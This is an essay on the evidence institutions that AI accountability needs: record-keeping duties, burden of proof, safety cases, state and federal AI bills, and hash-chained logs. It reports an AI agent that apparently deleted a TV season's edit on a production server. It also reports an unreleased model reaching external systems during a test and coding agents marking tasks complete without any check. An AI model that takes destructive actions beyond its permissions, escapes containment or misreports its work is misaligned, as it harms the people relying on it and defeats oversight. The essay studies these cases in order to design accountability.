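# Evidence institutions for AI governance: the records, tests, audits and public bodies that accountability needs

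## What makes an AI regime governable

AI governance means controlling how organisations build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, public agencies, company rules and agreements between states. All of it depends on evidence. To enforce a safety rule, a regulator must establish what a system did, what its developer (the organisation that built it) knew, and what its deployer (the organisation that put it to use) allowed it to do. An evidence institution is a lasting body or legal duty that produces, keeps, checks or acts on evidence about AI systems. Examples include a public accident investigator and a statute that requires companies to keep certain records for five years. A company's voluntary report on its own testing does not qualify, however good it is, because the company can stop publishing whenever publication becomes awkward.

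A small case illustrates most of the problem. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reported that an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions, had deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server and wiped out months of work. Both accounts use the word "reportedly". An official who had to decide whether the agent caused the loss would need five things.

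- A record of what happened on the server: which account issued the delete command, when, on whose instruction and with what permissions. An editor or an old clean-up script using the same login could have done identical damage. The record also has to survive the accident and the days after it, which is the purpose of tamper-evident logs, files that reveal later alteration.
- A right to see that record. The production company, the seller of the agent, the developer of the underlying model and the cloud host may each hold a part of it, and each has a reason to keep back the part that points to its own mistake.
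- A competent reader, someone who can tell an agent that misread its instructions from an agent that followed bad instructions exactly.
- A standard. If the agent did issue the command, the official has found a cause and not yet a fault. Fault depends on what a careful company does before it gives an agent access to finished work: separate backups, say, or a person's approval for every deletion.
- A power to act on the answer, by ordering compensation, fining someone or keeping the product off the market until the seller repairs it.

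An AI regime cannot make up for lacking one component by having more of another. For example, an office with no right to demand logs gains nothing when companies log ten times as much.

### What "regime" and "governable" mean

Lawyers use "regime" for a body of rules and the authorities that apply it, as in a licensing regime for pharmacists. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) uses the word much more broadly, for a social and economic configuration that includes markets, data centres, investors' expectations and the distribution of power. In Herrera's account, finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure limits capability, and capability makes productivity possible but does not guarantee it. Hopes of future productivity then attract more finance. Problems arise when these parts move at different speeds, for instance when capability grows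 faster than organisations can absorb it or governments can respond.

The wider sense is useful in practice because governing AI as a tool means only checking one system for safety, accuracy, fairness and compliance. Herrera keeps those checks but thinks they are too narrow once other organisations have arranged their work around a system and cannot easily replace it. In the Swedish case, inspectors examining the agent might find out why one season disappeared, but they would not learn whether a third of the country's studios depended on the same supplier and so were exposed to the same defect.

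For questions of accountability, the most useful meaning of "regime" lies between the lawyer's and Herrera's. An AI regime is the rules, public bodies, companies and routine practices through which people develop, use and control AI. This definition extends beyond the law because much depends on whether engineers actually keep the logs that a policy requires. Unlike Herrera's configuration, it includes interest rates and power stations only where they affect control. A regime is governable when its authorities can find out what is happening, judge it against a standard and change it.

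Herrera lists four institutional capacities that cover parts of this definition. Observability (detecting changes) and interpretability (understanding how a change in one part of the regime affects the others) are capacities for finding out. Controllability (having instruments that alter the course of events) and adaptability (revising those instruments) are capacities for changing things. Nothing on the list corresponds to judging, which is a gap because an authority can watch a market closely and hold strong powers without an agreed idea of what is unacceptable. Herrera offers the scheme as a set of concepts for later research to test, so it can serve as a checklist but is not evidence about which governments do better.

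### Turning points

The work of Carlota Perez, a scholar of innovation, offers one reason to build evidence institutions now rather than in ten years, when everyone understands the technology better. In *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, Perez (2012) divides each technological revolution since 1771 into two halves. During installation, which lasts two or three decades, financiers fund the new technology with little restraint from the state, and wealth concentrates. A crash follows. During deployment, which lasts another two or three decades, governments shape markets and the gains spread. The turning point is the recession between the two halves: 1793–97 after the canal mania, 1848–50 after the railway mania, 1890–95, and 1929–33 in Europe and 1929–43 in the United States.

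Perez attributes the length of the interval to how well governments build institutions that suit the technology, and suggests that resistance to the New Deal helped prolong the American slump. She also observes that mass production supported institutions as different as those of Keynesian democracy, Nazi fascism and Soviet socialism.

Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, takes the unfashionable view that AI is a key development within the computing revolution that began in the 1970s and is still spreading, much as plastics arrived midway through the revolution in mass production. On her account, the state stands back in the early decades of a revolution and lets investors experiment, but once people understand the technology's potential, governments have to introduce many new institutions and regulations. If AI belongs to a revolution that is already half complete, governments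 should no longer stand back.

Political scientists have a related idea, the critical juncture, which requires neither a crash nor a golden age. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, describe it as a period, fairly short compared with the stability that follows, in which the economic, cultural and organisational limits on political action loosen. Powerful people have more options than usual, and their choices last because they close off alternatives and set up institutions that reinforce themselves. Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, adds that an analyst must specify which institution the juncture is critical for, since some institutions come through a general upheaval unchanged.

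*Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) applies the idea of critical junctures to AI. It uses the version in Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Nations Fail*, in which a shock magnifies small differences that existed beforehand. For example, the Black Death made labour scarce all over Europe, but serfdom hardened in the east, where lords capped wages, and feudalism weakened in the west, where they did not. Capoccia and Kelemen emphasise decisions made during the juncture, while Acemoglu and Robinson emphasise the conditions before it. This disagreement matters less to someone designing an evidence institution, because a public testing laboratory that opens this year is both a decision made now and a prior condition for the next shock.

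But historians can identify such periods far more easily than the people living through them. In 2012 Perez dated the current turning point "2007–???" and marked it "We are here". In 2024 she still read populism and new monopolies as signs of a mid-way turning point, although no earlier interval on her own chart had lasted more than fourteen years. Others read the same model differently. The newsletter issue Just Two Things' *29 June 2022. Innovation* (2022) puts the crash in 2002 and deployment after it, and adds that political settlements have often arrived late. Britain's Reform Act, for example, came in 1832, after a deployment period that the newsletter dates from 1797 to 1829. Stratechery, another newsletter, also suggests that the two decades after the dotcom crash were the golden age. Battelle, in *Is AI the "Big Bang" or Merely a "Turning Point"?*, thinks AI may itself be the turning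 point of the internet revolution, provided its benefits reach more than a few oligarchs.

The stock market doesn't settle the question either. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that three in four booms that needed a physical buildout ended in a bust, from a set of about 200. AI shares two traits with the booms that went bust: investors can buy shares in companies devoted purely to AI, and outside money, much of it debt, pays for the construction. Unlike them, it already has paying customers. The crash in Perez's sequence may therefore be still to come, may have already happened, or may never happen. Her model fits turning points in 2002, in 2007 and in the present, so an official cannot use it to decide what to do in December 2026.

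Capoccia records two further doubts, which apply to critical junctures in general. The first is that many institutions change gradually, as people add new rules to old ones or reinterpret the old ones, so no single moment decides much. The second is that where authorities seldom enforce formal rules, people don't invest in complying with them, and the choices made at the founding have little lasting effect.

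A more modest argument remains, and it needs no theory of long waves. While legislators wait, old law decides new cases. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study in which American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because existing statutes covered only the former. No legislature had chosen that outcome for deepfakes. Evidence is also lost, since an inquiry in March cannot examine a log that nobody kept in October. And where authorities do enforce the rules, companies buy equipment and train staff to suit them, so later changes cost more. The findings on gradual change weaken this last point but do not refute it, because a government that misses the moment can still fix the rules piece by piece, though at a higher cost.

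On this reading, a turning point is the period when a technology is already widespread and the institutions that will govern it are still being settled, and late 2026 is such a period. In May, Nagar and Eaves cited a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that the length of the human software tasks AI can complete had been doubling every seven months. By October, an agent reportedly had access to the production server of a television show. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue is 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, so customers already pay for the technology at very large scale.

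### From a technology to accountability

Logging software, tests of AI models and tools for tracing an image's origin already exist, but accountability takes more than engineering, and much of the work remains.

1. A technology makes a record or a test possible. Somebody still has to switch it on, pay for it and keep the results, and a company that expects embarrassing results will hesitate. Reliable records therefore need a duty to make them.
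2. The results start out in the hands of the company they concern. Outsiders see them through a legal right or through the company's goodwill, and goodwill is weakest when the results are bad.
3. Access gives an outsider files. Turning files into a finding takes staff, equipment and time.
4. A finding describes what happened. Only a standard makes it a breach.
5. A breach changes nothing until a body with authority responds to it, and until the people affected can challenge the response.

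Technology makes the first step possible and can help a great deal with the reading in the third. People have to establish the rest by law or agreement. This claim is easiest to dispute for the second step. People would still have to require publication and decide what to withhold to protect privacy and trade secrets, even if an engineer built a system that published its logs automatically.

Banking offers a precedent for failure at the third step. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes Basel II, the international framework on how much capital banks must hold. It required large banks to disclose their internal risk models, but regulators lacked the technical capacity to check whether the models did what the banks claimed. The paper says the consequences became visible in the crisis of 2008. The two works it cites date from 2002 and 2007, so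 they can support the point about weak capacity but not the link to the crisis. Even so, the example shows the difference between disclosure and knowledge, because banks could disclose everything the rules required and regulators still could not tell whether the models worked as claimed.

Engin and colleagues derive six "ability conditions" from cases like this, which are things a governing institution must be able to do in practice. The right-hand column below gives a hypothetical example of how each condition could fail in the Swedish case.

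| Ability condition | What follows when it is missing | The deleted season |
|---|---|---|
| Use: run digital systems as instruments of government | Public authority passes to private firms by default | The official cannot search millions of log entries and asks the agent's seller to do it |
| Understand: grasp what a system does and why | Explanations satisfy a disclosure rule without informing anyone | The seller sends forty pages that nobody in the office can assess |
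| Inspect: verify behaviour independently | Faults accumulate without correction | Nobody reruns the agent on a copy of the server to see whether it deletes again |
| Contest: challenge an operator's claims | Rights of challenge exist only on paper | Producer and seller blame each other, and the official can refute neither |
| Enforce: verify compliance and detect evasion | Formal authority covers systems whose real behaviour nobody can check | The seller promises an approval step for deletions, and the official cannot tell whether it works |
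| Adapt: update as systems change | The rules fit yesterday's systems | The next version divides the work among several agents, and the old log format does not distinguish them |

"Enforce" here means only checking and detection. Punishment falls under what Engin and colleagues call legitimacy, the basis on which authority can justify itself and answer for its acts. They point out that engineers can make a system answerable by logging its outputs and letting an inspector examine its logic, but accountability requires a person or institution that others can sanction, remove or overrule. Even with a perfect log of the deletion, there might be no one to hold responsible. They describe a state with ability but no legitimacy as having "authoritarian efficiency", and one with legitimacy but no ability as having "institutional impotence".

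They say the earliest practical test of whether an AI regime is governable comes at purchasing. A public body loses most of its leverage before the system runs if it cannot write inspection requirements into the contract or check the supplier's claims against them.

AI itself makes records harder to interpret. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that institutions have long treated competent-looking work as a sign of competence, and that AI undermines this because it makes plausible documents easier to produce much faster than it makes them easier to check. The paper is an opinion piece and measures nothing, but the mechanism is easy to see in compliance work. When a model can draft a polished safety report in minutes, the polish no longer indicates competence, and a regulator who merely collects reports will have very little evidence, however many are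 on file.

A serious objection to all this is that some institutions cannot work until the technology improves, and Engin and colleagues concede much of it. A regulator can order transparency without being able to tell whether a system is transparent. Some systems give different outputs to the same input, so an inspector may fail to reproduce a fault. Audits (independent checks against a standard) do not suit agents if all the questions are fixed in advance. Lovén adds that current metadata do not record what an investigator would want to know about AI-assisted work: which model produced it, what data the model was trained on, what prompt it was given, and which human decisions came before. C2PA, a technical standard for attesting the origin of content, covers media files, but there is no equivalent for legal opinions or audit reports. Nobody could yet comply with a statute that required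 a complete chain of origin for every such document.

The reply is right about some questions and wrong about others, and a designer has to sort them. It may not yet be possible to establish why the agent deleted the season. But ordinary computer records can show which login issued the command, when, and who granted the permission, and that might well be enough to divide responsibility between the producer and the seller.

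Waiting also has a drawback that the reply leaves out. Engin and colleagues want governability built in from the start because nobody can add it properly later, and suppliers have little reason to build it in unless a buyer or regulator insists. It is sensible to impose the duties that existing tools can meet immediately, and to write the rest as questions that companies must answer, without prescribing a method, so that they can adopt better tools later. Some of those questions will go unanswered for years. In the meantime, the result of a dispute will depend on the burden of proof, the rule that determines who loses if the evidence is missing or inconclusive.

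## Deciding what must be proved and who must prove it

The designer of an AI regime should start from a decision an official will have to make and work back to the evidence. People who start from the evidence tend to end up with forms that companies fill in and nobody reads. The designer should write down the decision and list the claims that would reverse it if false, then ask of each claim what would show that it is true, who holds that material, and who loses if it is never produced. The regime should not require documents that could not change the decision.

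| Decision | Claims it rests on | Evidence for them | A common way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a developer to release a model | The chance of a stated harm, in a stated use, is below a stated limit; the safeguards work; testers examined the version now on sale | Test results, attempts to break the safeguards, version records | Tests cover past behaviour, and the decision concerns future behaviour |
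| Find that a company broke a rule | The rule covered this company on that date; the company did something else | Computing and revenue figures, the rule's wording on that date, internal logs | The company has since rewritten the document it had to follow |
| Compensate a victim | The system caused the loss; someone was at fault, where the law requires fault; the loss comes to a certain sum | System logs, the victim's own records, the habits of careful companies | The victim cannot get the logs |
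| Trust another country's pledge | Its developers keep to the agreed limit; others would notice a breach in time to respond | Chip counts, power use, inspections | A secret site appears in none of these |

The four decisions require different evidence even when they concern the same model. A company that skipped a test the law required has broken a rule, whether or not its model is dangerous. A victim needs proof about one event. The producers of the deleted Swedish season would have to show that the agent issued the command on their server. Knowing that such agents delete the wrong files once in every ten thousand jobs would hardly help them. A release decision depends on that rate, because it is made before anything has happened.

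Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof (who must prove a claim) from the standard of proof (how convincing the evidence must be). The standard is "more likely than not" in most civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones. A drafter also has to specify which claim the standard applies to. If a rule requires proof that a catastrophe will happen, rather than that the chance of one exceeds 1%, a court applying the "more likely than not" standard will allow a model with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe.

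### Whether to wait for better evidence

Many people want governments to wait until they know more before regulating AI. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep existing law until regulators understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with ordinary computers. For example, if a chatbot explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium but people can easily find the same explanation with a search engine, suppressing the chatbot's answer has drawbacks and protects nobody. A regulator who never measured what people could already find would not know this. Casado complains that the debate about marginal risk still consists of research questions and hypotheticals.

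The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that any estimate of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is meaningless because nobody has past data to calibrate it against. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress raised a similar doubt about SB 1047, a California safety bill, writing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for rules with an empirical basis.

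*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements and replies to them. Its main objection is that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies publish what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure, and many of them work for the industry or take its money. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety, since the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it was destroyed during a launch. A government that demands strong evidence but lets companies withhold it may never get it. The paper compares the sceptics with a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

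The comparison with tobacco shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that Casado or Narayanan does. The paper's distinction between substantive and process rules is more useful. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules limit how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to require a label, because the label produces information.

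The paper lists fifteen duties and institutions of the second kind. Developers would have to register frontier models, report their internal risk assessments, commission independent ones, document how they would shut a system down, and report incidents. By its count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of the fifteen fully in place, while Britain and the United States each had only a government AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions studied had given courts the power to compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, which is the measure that would help a judge most.

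The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues aim some of their criticism at *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, five of whom had company ties that the article did not list. Those ties are a reason to read the article closely, but they don't make its argument wrong. The article called for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal policy". In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested in the month of the veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) go further by counting simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. They also want policy to generate evidence as well as follow it, through disclosure, outside evaluation and systems for reporting harm, and Casper and colleagues ask for nearly the same things.

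Sceptics want proof of marginal risk before regulation. Nobody outside a developer can measure that risk well without knowing what people use its models for, and the developer holds that information. Sceptics who sincerely want this proof should therefore also support the reporting duties that would provide this information.

A narrower disagreement remains over how strong the evidence must be before a government stops somebody from doing something. The line between process and substance is also less firm than the food example suggests. A duty to write a safety assessment is a process rule, but it becomes substantive once an official can refuse a release because the assessment is poor. Casper and colleagues answer the charge that paperwork leads to bans by saying it will do so only if the information persuades people. That seems right, but they are less convincing about the harm of needless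 paperwork, which they call "practically negligible" without measuring it.

In *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, Kim (2026) used a simulation to estimate the effect of institutional delay. The simulation has two S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1, one for the spread of AI and one for how much of it institutions cover. Kim counts the gap as "social burden" whenever the AI curve is higher, and adds it up over fifteen years. Two figures from the EU AI Act set the institutional curve. The first is the 1.67 years between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the Act's entry into force in August 2024, and the second is the two years the Act then allowed before its general application. In the simulation, starting a year earlier cuts the burden by 64.2%, while shortening the rollout from two years to one cuts it by 30.3%. Kim concludes that governments should act early,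 with guidelines if a full law would take too long.

Those results follow almost entirely from the model's setup. Kim puts the midpoint of the institutional curve at L + D/2, so cutting L by a year moves the midpoint a year earlier, while cutting D by a year moves it six months earlier. The area between two curves of this shape is roughly the distance between their midpoints, which is 1.67 years in the baseline. Moving the midpoint a year earlier therefore removes about 60% of the area, and moving it six months earlier removes about 30%. Kim warns against reading the figures as predictions.

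The simulation's assumptions matter more than its precision. Kim derives the speed of the AI curve from a six-month doubling time for training compute and puts its midpoint one year after ChatGPT's launch, so AI reaches 94% of its final level by November 2025. Nobody measured any harm. Most important for the dispute about waiting, a bad rule fills the gap exactly as well as a good one, so the simulation cannot test the sceptics' fear that early rules will be worse. Delay has drawbacks, but the simulation doesn't establish how large they are.

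### How the default decides a close case

A hypothetical example shows why the burden of proof matters so much. Suppose wrongly blocking a harmless model causes a loss of 1, and wrongly releasing a harmful one causes a loss of 99. If *p* is the chance that the model would cause the harm, releasing it has an expected loss of 99*p*. Blocking it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, because a block is a mistake only when the model is harmless. Release has the lower expected loss when 99*p* < 1 − *p*, or when *p* is below 1%. In general, the threshold is the loss from a wrong block divided by the sum of the two losses.

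Now suppose the evidence only narrows *p* to between 0.1% and 10%, which would not be surprising for a kind of harm that nobody has seen yet.

| Chance of harm | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of a block | Expected cost of a one-month hold that settles the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 9.90 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

With the same tests, limit and costs, the outcome depends on who must prove the case. If the developer must show that the chance is below 1%, it fails because the evidence cannot exclude 10%, and the model stays off the market. If the government must show that the chance is above 1%, it fails because the evidence cannot exclude 0.1%, and the model goes on sale.

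An official might try to avoid the problem by taking an average, but the decision would then depend on how the figures were weighted. Putting 95% of the weight on the lowest figure and 5% on the highest gives about 0.6%, and the official releases the model. Spreading the weight evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 0.1% to 1% counts as much as 1% to 10%, gives about 2.1%, and the official blocks it. No test result shows which weighting is correct, and in a lawsuit each side would find an expert to defend the weighting that favored it.

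If officials release the model when the chance is really 10%, their expected loss is 9 units more than if they had blocked it. If they block it when the chance is really 0.1%, their expected loss is only 0.9 units more than if they had released it. These losses favour putting the burden on the developer. But if a wrong block loses 10 units instead of 1, perhaps because the model would speed up the search for cancer drugs, the limit rises to about 9%. Wrongly blocking the model then adds 9.9 units of expected loss, while wrongly releasing it adds 0.9, so blocking is the bigger mistake. The choice of burden therefore depends on a judgement about how much a delay harms society, which testing the model can't provide.

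The last column assumes that the loss of 1 comes from a year's ban and that one month of further testing settles the matter. Under those assumptions, a temporary hold does better than both release and a ban across the whole range. The assumptions favor the hold, because a month of testing will often settle nothing and a government could keep renewing the hold. Still, a short hold with a firm end date does much less harm than either permanent mistake, and the argument about American law below is partly about whether to allow one.

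### Three places to put the burden

In aviation and nuclear power, the company bears the burden of proof and must meet it with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for an AI model might begin with the main claim that the model, when used by the public with certain safeguards, will not give serious help to anyone building a biological weapon. That claim rests on smaller ones: the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge, the safeguards stop most requests for the rest, and staff will notice the attempts that get through. Each smaller claim has its own evidence, and a reviewer looks for the weakest claim.

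OpenAI has moved towards this method. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes the rigour of aviation hard to match. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Checking earlier is better than checking only at launch, since a model can do damage inside the company that built it.

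OpenAI both argues the case and judges it, which is a weakness. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management may accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. The company must have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for this. An outside judge would help if it had the expertise to find weak claims in a long and fluent document, but the company would still choose which evidence to include. If nobody can meet the standard, the requirement amounts to a ban.

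Despite these problems, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence, and puts that party at a disadvantage if it stays silent. Without a duty like this, a company is often legally safer if it doesn't find out about dangers. Casper and colleagues quote ordinary legal advice that warns companies against letting engineers describe dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may one day read their emails.

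California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, imposes a lighter burden and has applied since 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, endorsed the bill and noted that companies would face monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in their own frameworks. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish their own safety protocols, and both laws require them to report incidents.

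To enforce such a law, the state compares what the company wrote with what it did. Nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If the company promised in its framework to run a test before every release, and the logs show a release with no test, the state can prove a breach. A fixed threshold also does less damage here than it would in a ban. The 10^26 threshold will miss dangerous models that took less computing to train and will cover some harmless ones, but, as Casper and colleagues argue about process rules in general, covering a harmless model only creates some extra paperwork.

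However, the company writes its own standard, and a company that promises little will rarely breach it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian law and the EU AI Act. When it published this document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. An enforcer who can rely only on the public document may be unable to hold OpenAI to those practices.

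Companies can also change their safety rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had called its safety rulebook outdated and was rewriting it, after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal test. A responsible company should rewrite its rules after such a failure, but an enforcer needs every dated version. California's law helps by requiring large developers to publish material changes and the reasons for them.

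These laws passed largely because they require little that is new. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Anthropic likewise said that SB 53 would formalise what it and other developers already did. The public still benefits, because a company can no longer quietly drop a commitment when it becomes inconvenient, but this does not show whether a model is safe enough to release.

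A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and that Politico published on 16 October 2026, would require the government to prove that a model is dangerous. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the same thresholds.

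Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who examine the model. The court would also have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft has no matching instruction about the harm of leaving the model on the market. In the worked example, that comes close to asking the judge to count the 1 for blocking the model and ignore the 99 for leaving it on the market. With evidence that ran from 0.1% to 10%, Commerce would lose even under a neutral rule, and the word "imminent" would make its task harder.

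Anthropic has a serious argument for putting some of the burden of proof on the state. A government that can remove a product without proof can also threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety, and Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that a capricious administration has already targeted. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that courts should act fast in an emergency, as they can over workplace dangers, and apply a meaningful standard that is not "so high that the power never gets used" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

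Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, uses the workplace comparison to criticize the draft. Under American occupational safety law, the government can obtain a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer, which stops the danger while the case is argued. Mowshowitz wants the same for AI models, with a quick right of challenge, and thinks a formal procedure would be better than the government's improvised action against Anthropic's model Fable 5. This is the temporary hold from the table. It also addresses much of the worry about abuse, provided the order expires unless the government returns with evidence.

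The draft has a bigger problem with the source of that evidence than with the legal standard. Evaluators would certify themselves, and the developer could pay them. Mowshowitz suspects that the evaluator a developer picked would often be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, also relies on outside evaluators but sets standards and licensing for them. Hashim prefers it for that reason and because it makes a dangerous model easier to block, but thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

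Anthropic has since shifted its position. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in early December that the leaked clause overriding state laws was too broad and that federal rules should mainly set a minimum. Amodei promised to support mandatory tests and audits, the blocking of models on safety grounds, and evaluators who work inside companies with access like employees'. Such evaluators could help Commerce more than a lower standard of proof would, because a department that must prove danger can succeed only if someone on its side has seen the evidence.

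A legislature can divide the burden of proof between the developer and the state within one law. For example, Commerce might obtain a 30-day hold on a model by showing a serious unanswered question about it. The developer would then have to answer with a safety case, and the hold would continue until it filed one. Commerce could make the ban lasting only by persuading a court that the chance of the stated harm exceeded a limit in the statute. The burden would start with the developer, while delay does little harm and the developer holds most of the evidence, and shift to the state once the order threatens to destroy a business.

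## Keeping records that outsiders can check

A government that has to prove a model dangerous will rely mostly on records the developer made for its own use before any dispute began. The legislature can decide in advance which records developers must keep. The last column of the table below gives proposed retention periods, which are longer than existing law requires.

| Record | Who creates it | Who holds it | How long to keep it |
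|---|---|---|---|
| Which model version ran, with its hidden instructions and safeguards | The developer numbers each version; the deployer's software copies the number into every log entry | Both | Ten years after the version leaves the market |
| What an agent did, and under whose authority | The software that runs the agent logs its actions; the deployer notes who granted each permission | Deployer, seller and cloud host, usually in pieces | The full log for six months, a short version for three years |
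| What changed after release | The developer's engineers | The developer, with a dated copy at the regulator | Ten years |
| Who approved the release or the use | The person who approved it | Developer or deployer | As long as the system is in use, and three years more |
| Where the system is in use | The deployer | A public register | Permanently, including entries for withdrawn systems |
| How much computing power the training took | The data centre's metering and billing systems | Developer and cloud company, separately | Ten years |

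The EU's new product liability directive gives a victim three years to sue after learning of the damage. The AI Act requires technical documentation to be kept for ten years.

Companies tend to neglect the records of changes and approvals. A developer can alter a chatbot's behaviour in an afternoon by rewriting its hidden instructions, without changing the product's name. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies point to an organisational chart when someone asks who oversees a system. A chart doesn't show who reviewed a given decision, or whether that person had the authority to stop it. For computing power, an outsider can compare the developer's figure with the cloud company's bills, and governments would need the same comparison to check one another's pledges.

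### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good method nobody can find a second text that matches it. In a hash-chained log, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. Khan and K S (2026) built such a log for coding agents in *Soei*, using a standard method, SHA-256.

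This example uses a toy hashing method that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0, and the four entries come from an invented log for the Swedish television server.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after someone changes 48 to 8 and rebuilds the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens 12 folders | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Agent deletes 48 files | 32 | 92 |
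| 3. Agent empties 3 backups | 27 | 47 |
| 4. Agent sends 1 report | 90 | 30 |

The hash of entry two is 32, the last two digits of 12 × 7 + 48 = 132. If the agent's seller later changes 48 files to 8 but not the hash, an inspector who recalculates the hash will get 92 instead of 32 and know that someone has tampered with the entry. If the seller also changes the hash to 92, the hash of entry three will be wrong, because 92 × 7 + 3 = 647 and the log has 27 instead of 47.

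But the seller holds the whole log and knows the method, so it can also recalculate every later hash in a fraction of a second, which makes the chain consistent again. The inspector can detect the change only if someone outside the company kept a copy of the original last hash, which was 90.

Lodging the latest hash with a regulator or a customer every hour takes only about 280 kilobytes a year, since a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes. The regulator can't learn anything about the company's business from the hash alone. Each deposit protects all the records before it, but the holder can still rewrite whatever it has added since. Hourly deposits therefore leave up to an hour of records exposed, which matters because an agent can delete a great deal in that time.

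A hash chain protects an entry only after the software writes it. If the agent logged in with an editor's password, the log will name the editor, and the hash will still be valid. Khan and K S studied 45 real coding sessions and found that 40 of the 3,548 file changes the agents requested never succeeded. A log of requests would list all 40 as if they had happened. Of 322 tasks that agents marked complete after editing code, 186 had no check of any kind between the edit and the task being marked complete. These rates come from one small collection of sessions, and other workplaces may do better or worse.

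Omissions are harder to catch than false entries, because an event that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain. Inspectors can find omissions by comparing the log with a second record, kept by someone with different interests. If the cloud host's files list 48 deletions and the seller's log lists none, the inspector can investigate those deletions.

### Whether the records answer the question

A true and complete log may still leave out what an investigator needs. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, measured how often people would go wrong if they took the presence of a record as proof that it was good enough. The benchmark covers eight kinds of record that agent systems produce, such as signed permissions, logs from a firewall that screens an agent's commands, and graphs of where data came from. It poses eight questions about a single decision:

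- who acted
- on whose authority
- what exactly they did, and what they were allowed to do
- which rule applied
- what evidence or reasoning the decision rested on
- which files, accounts or tools it touched
- which versions of the model and its instructions were running
- how strongly anyone can verify the answers

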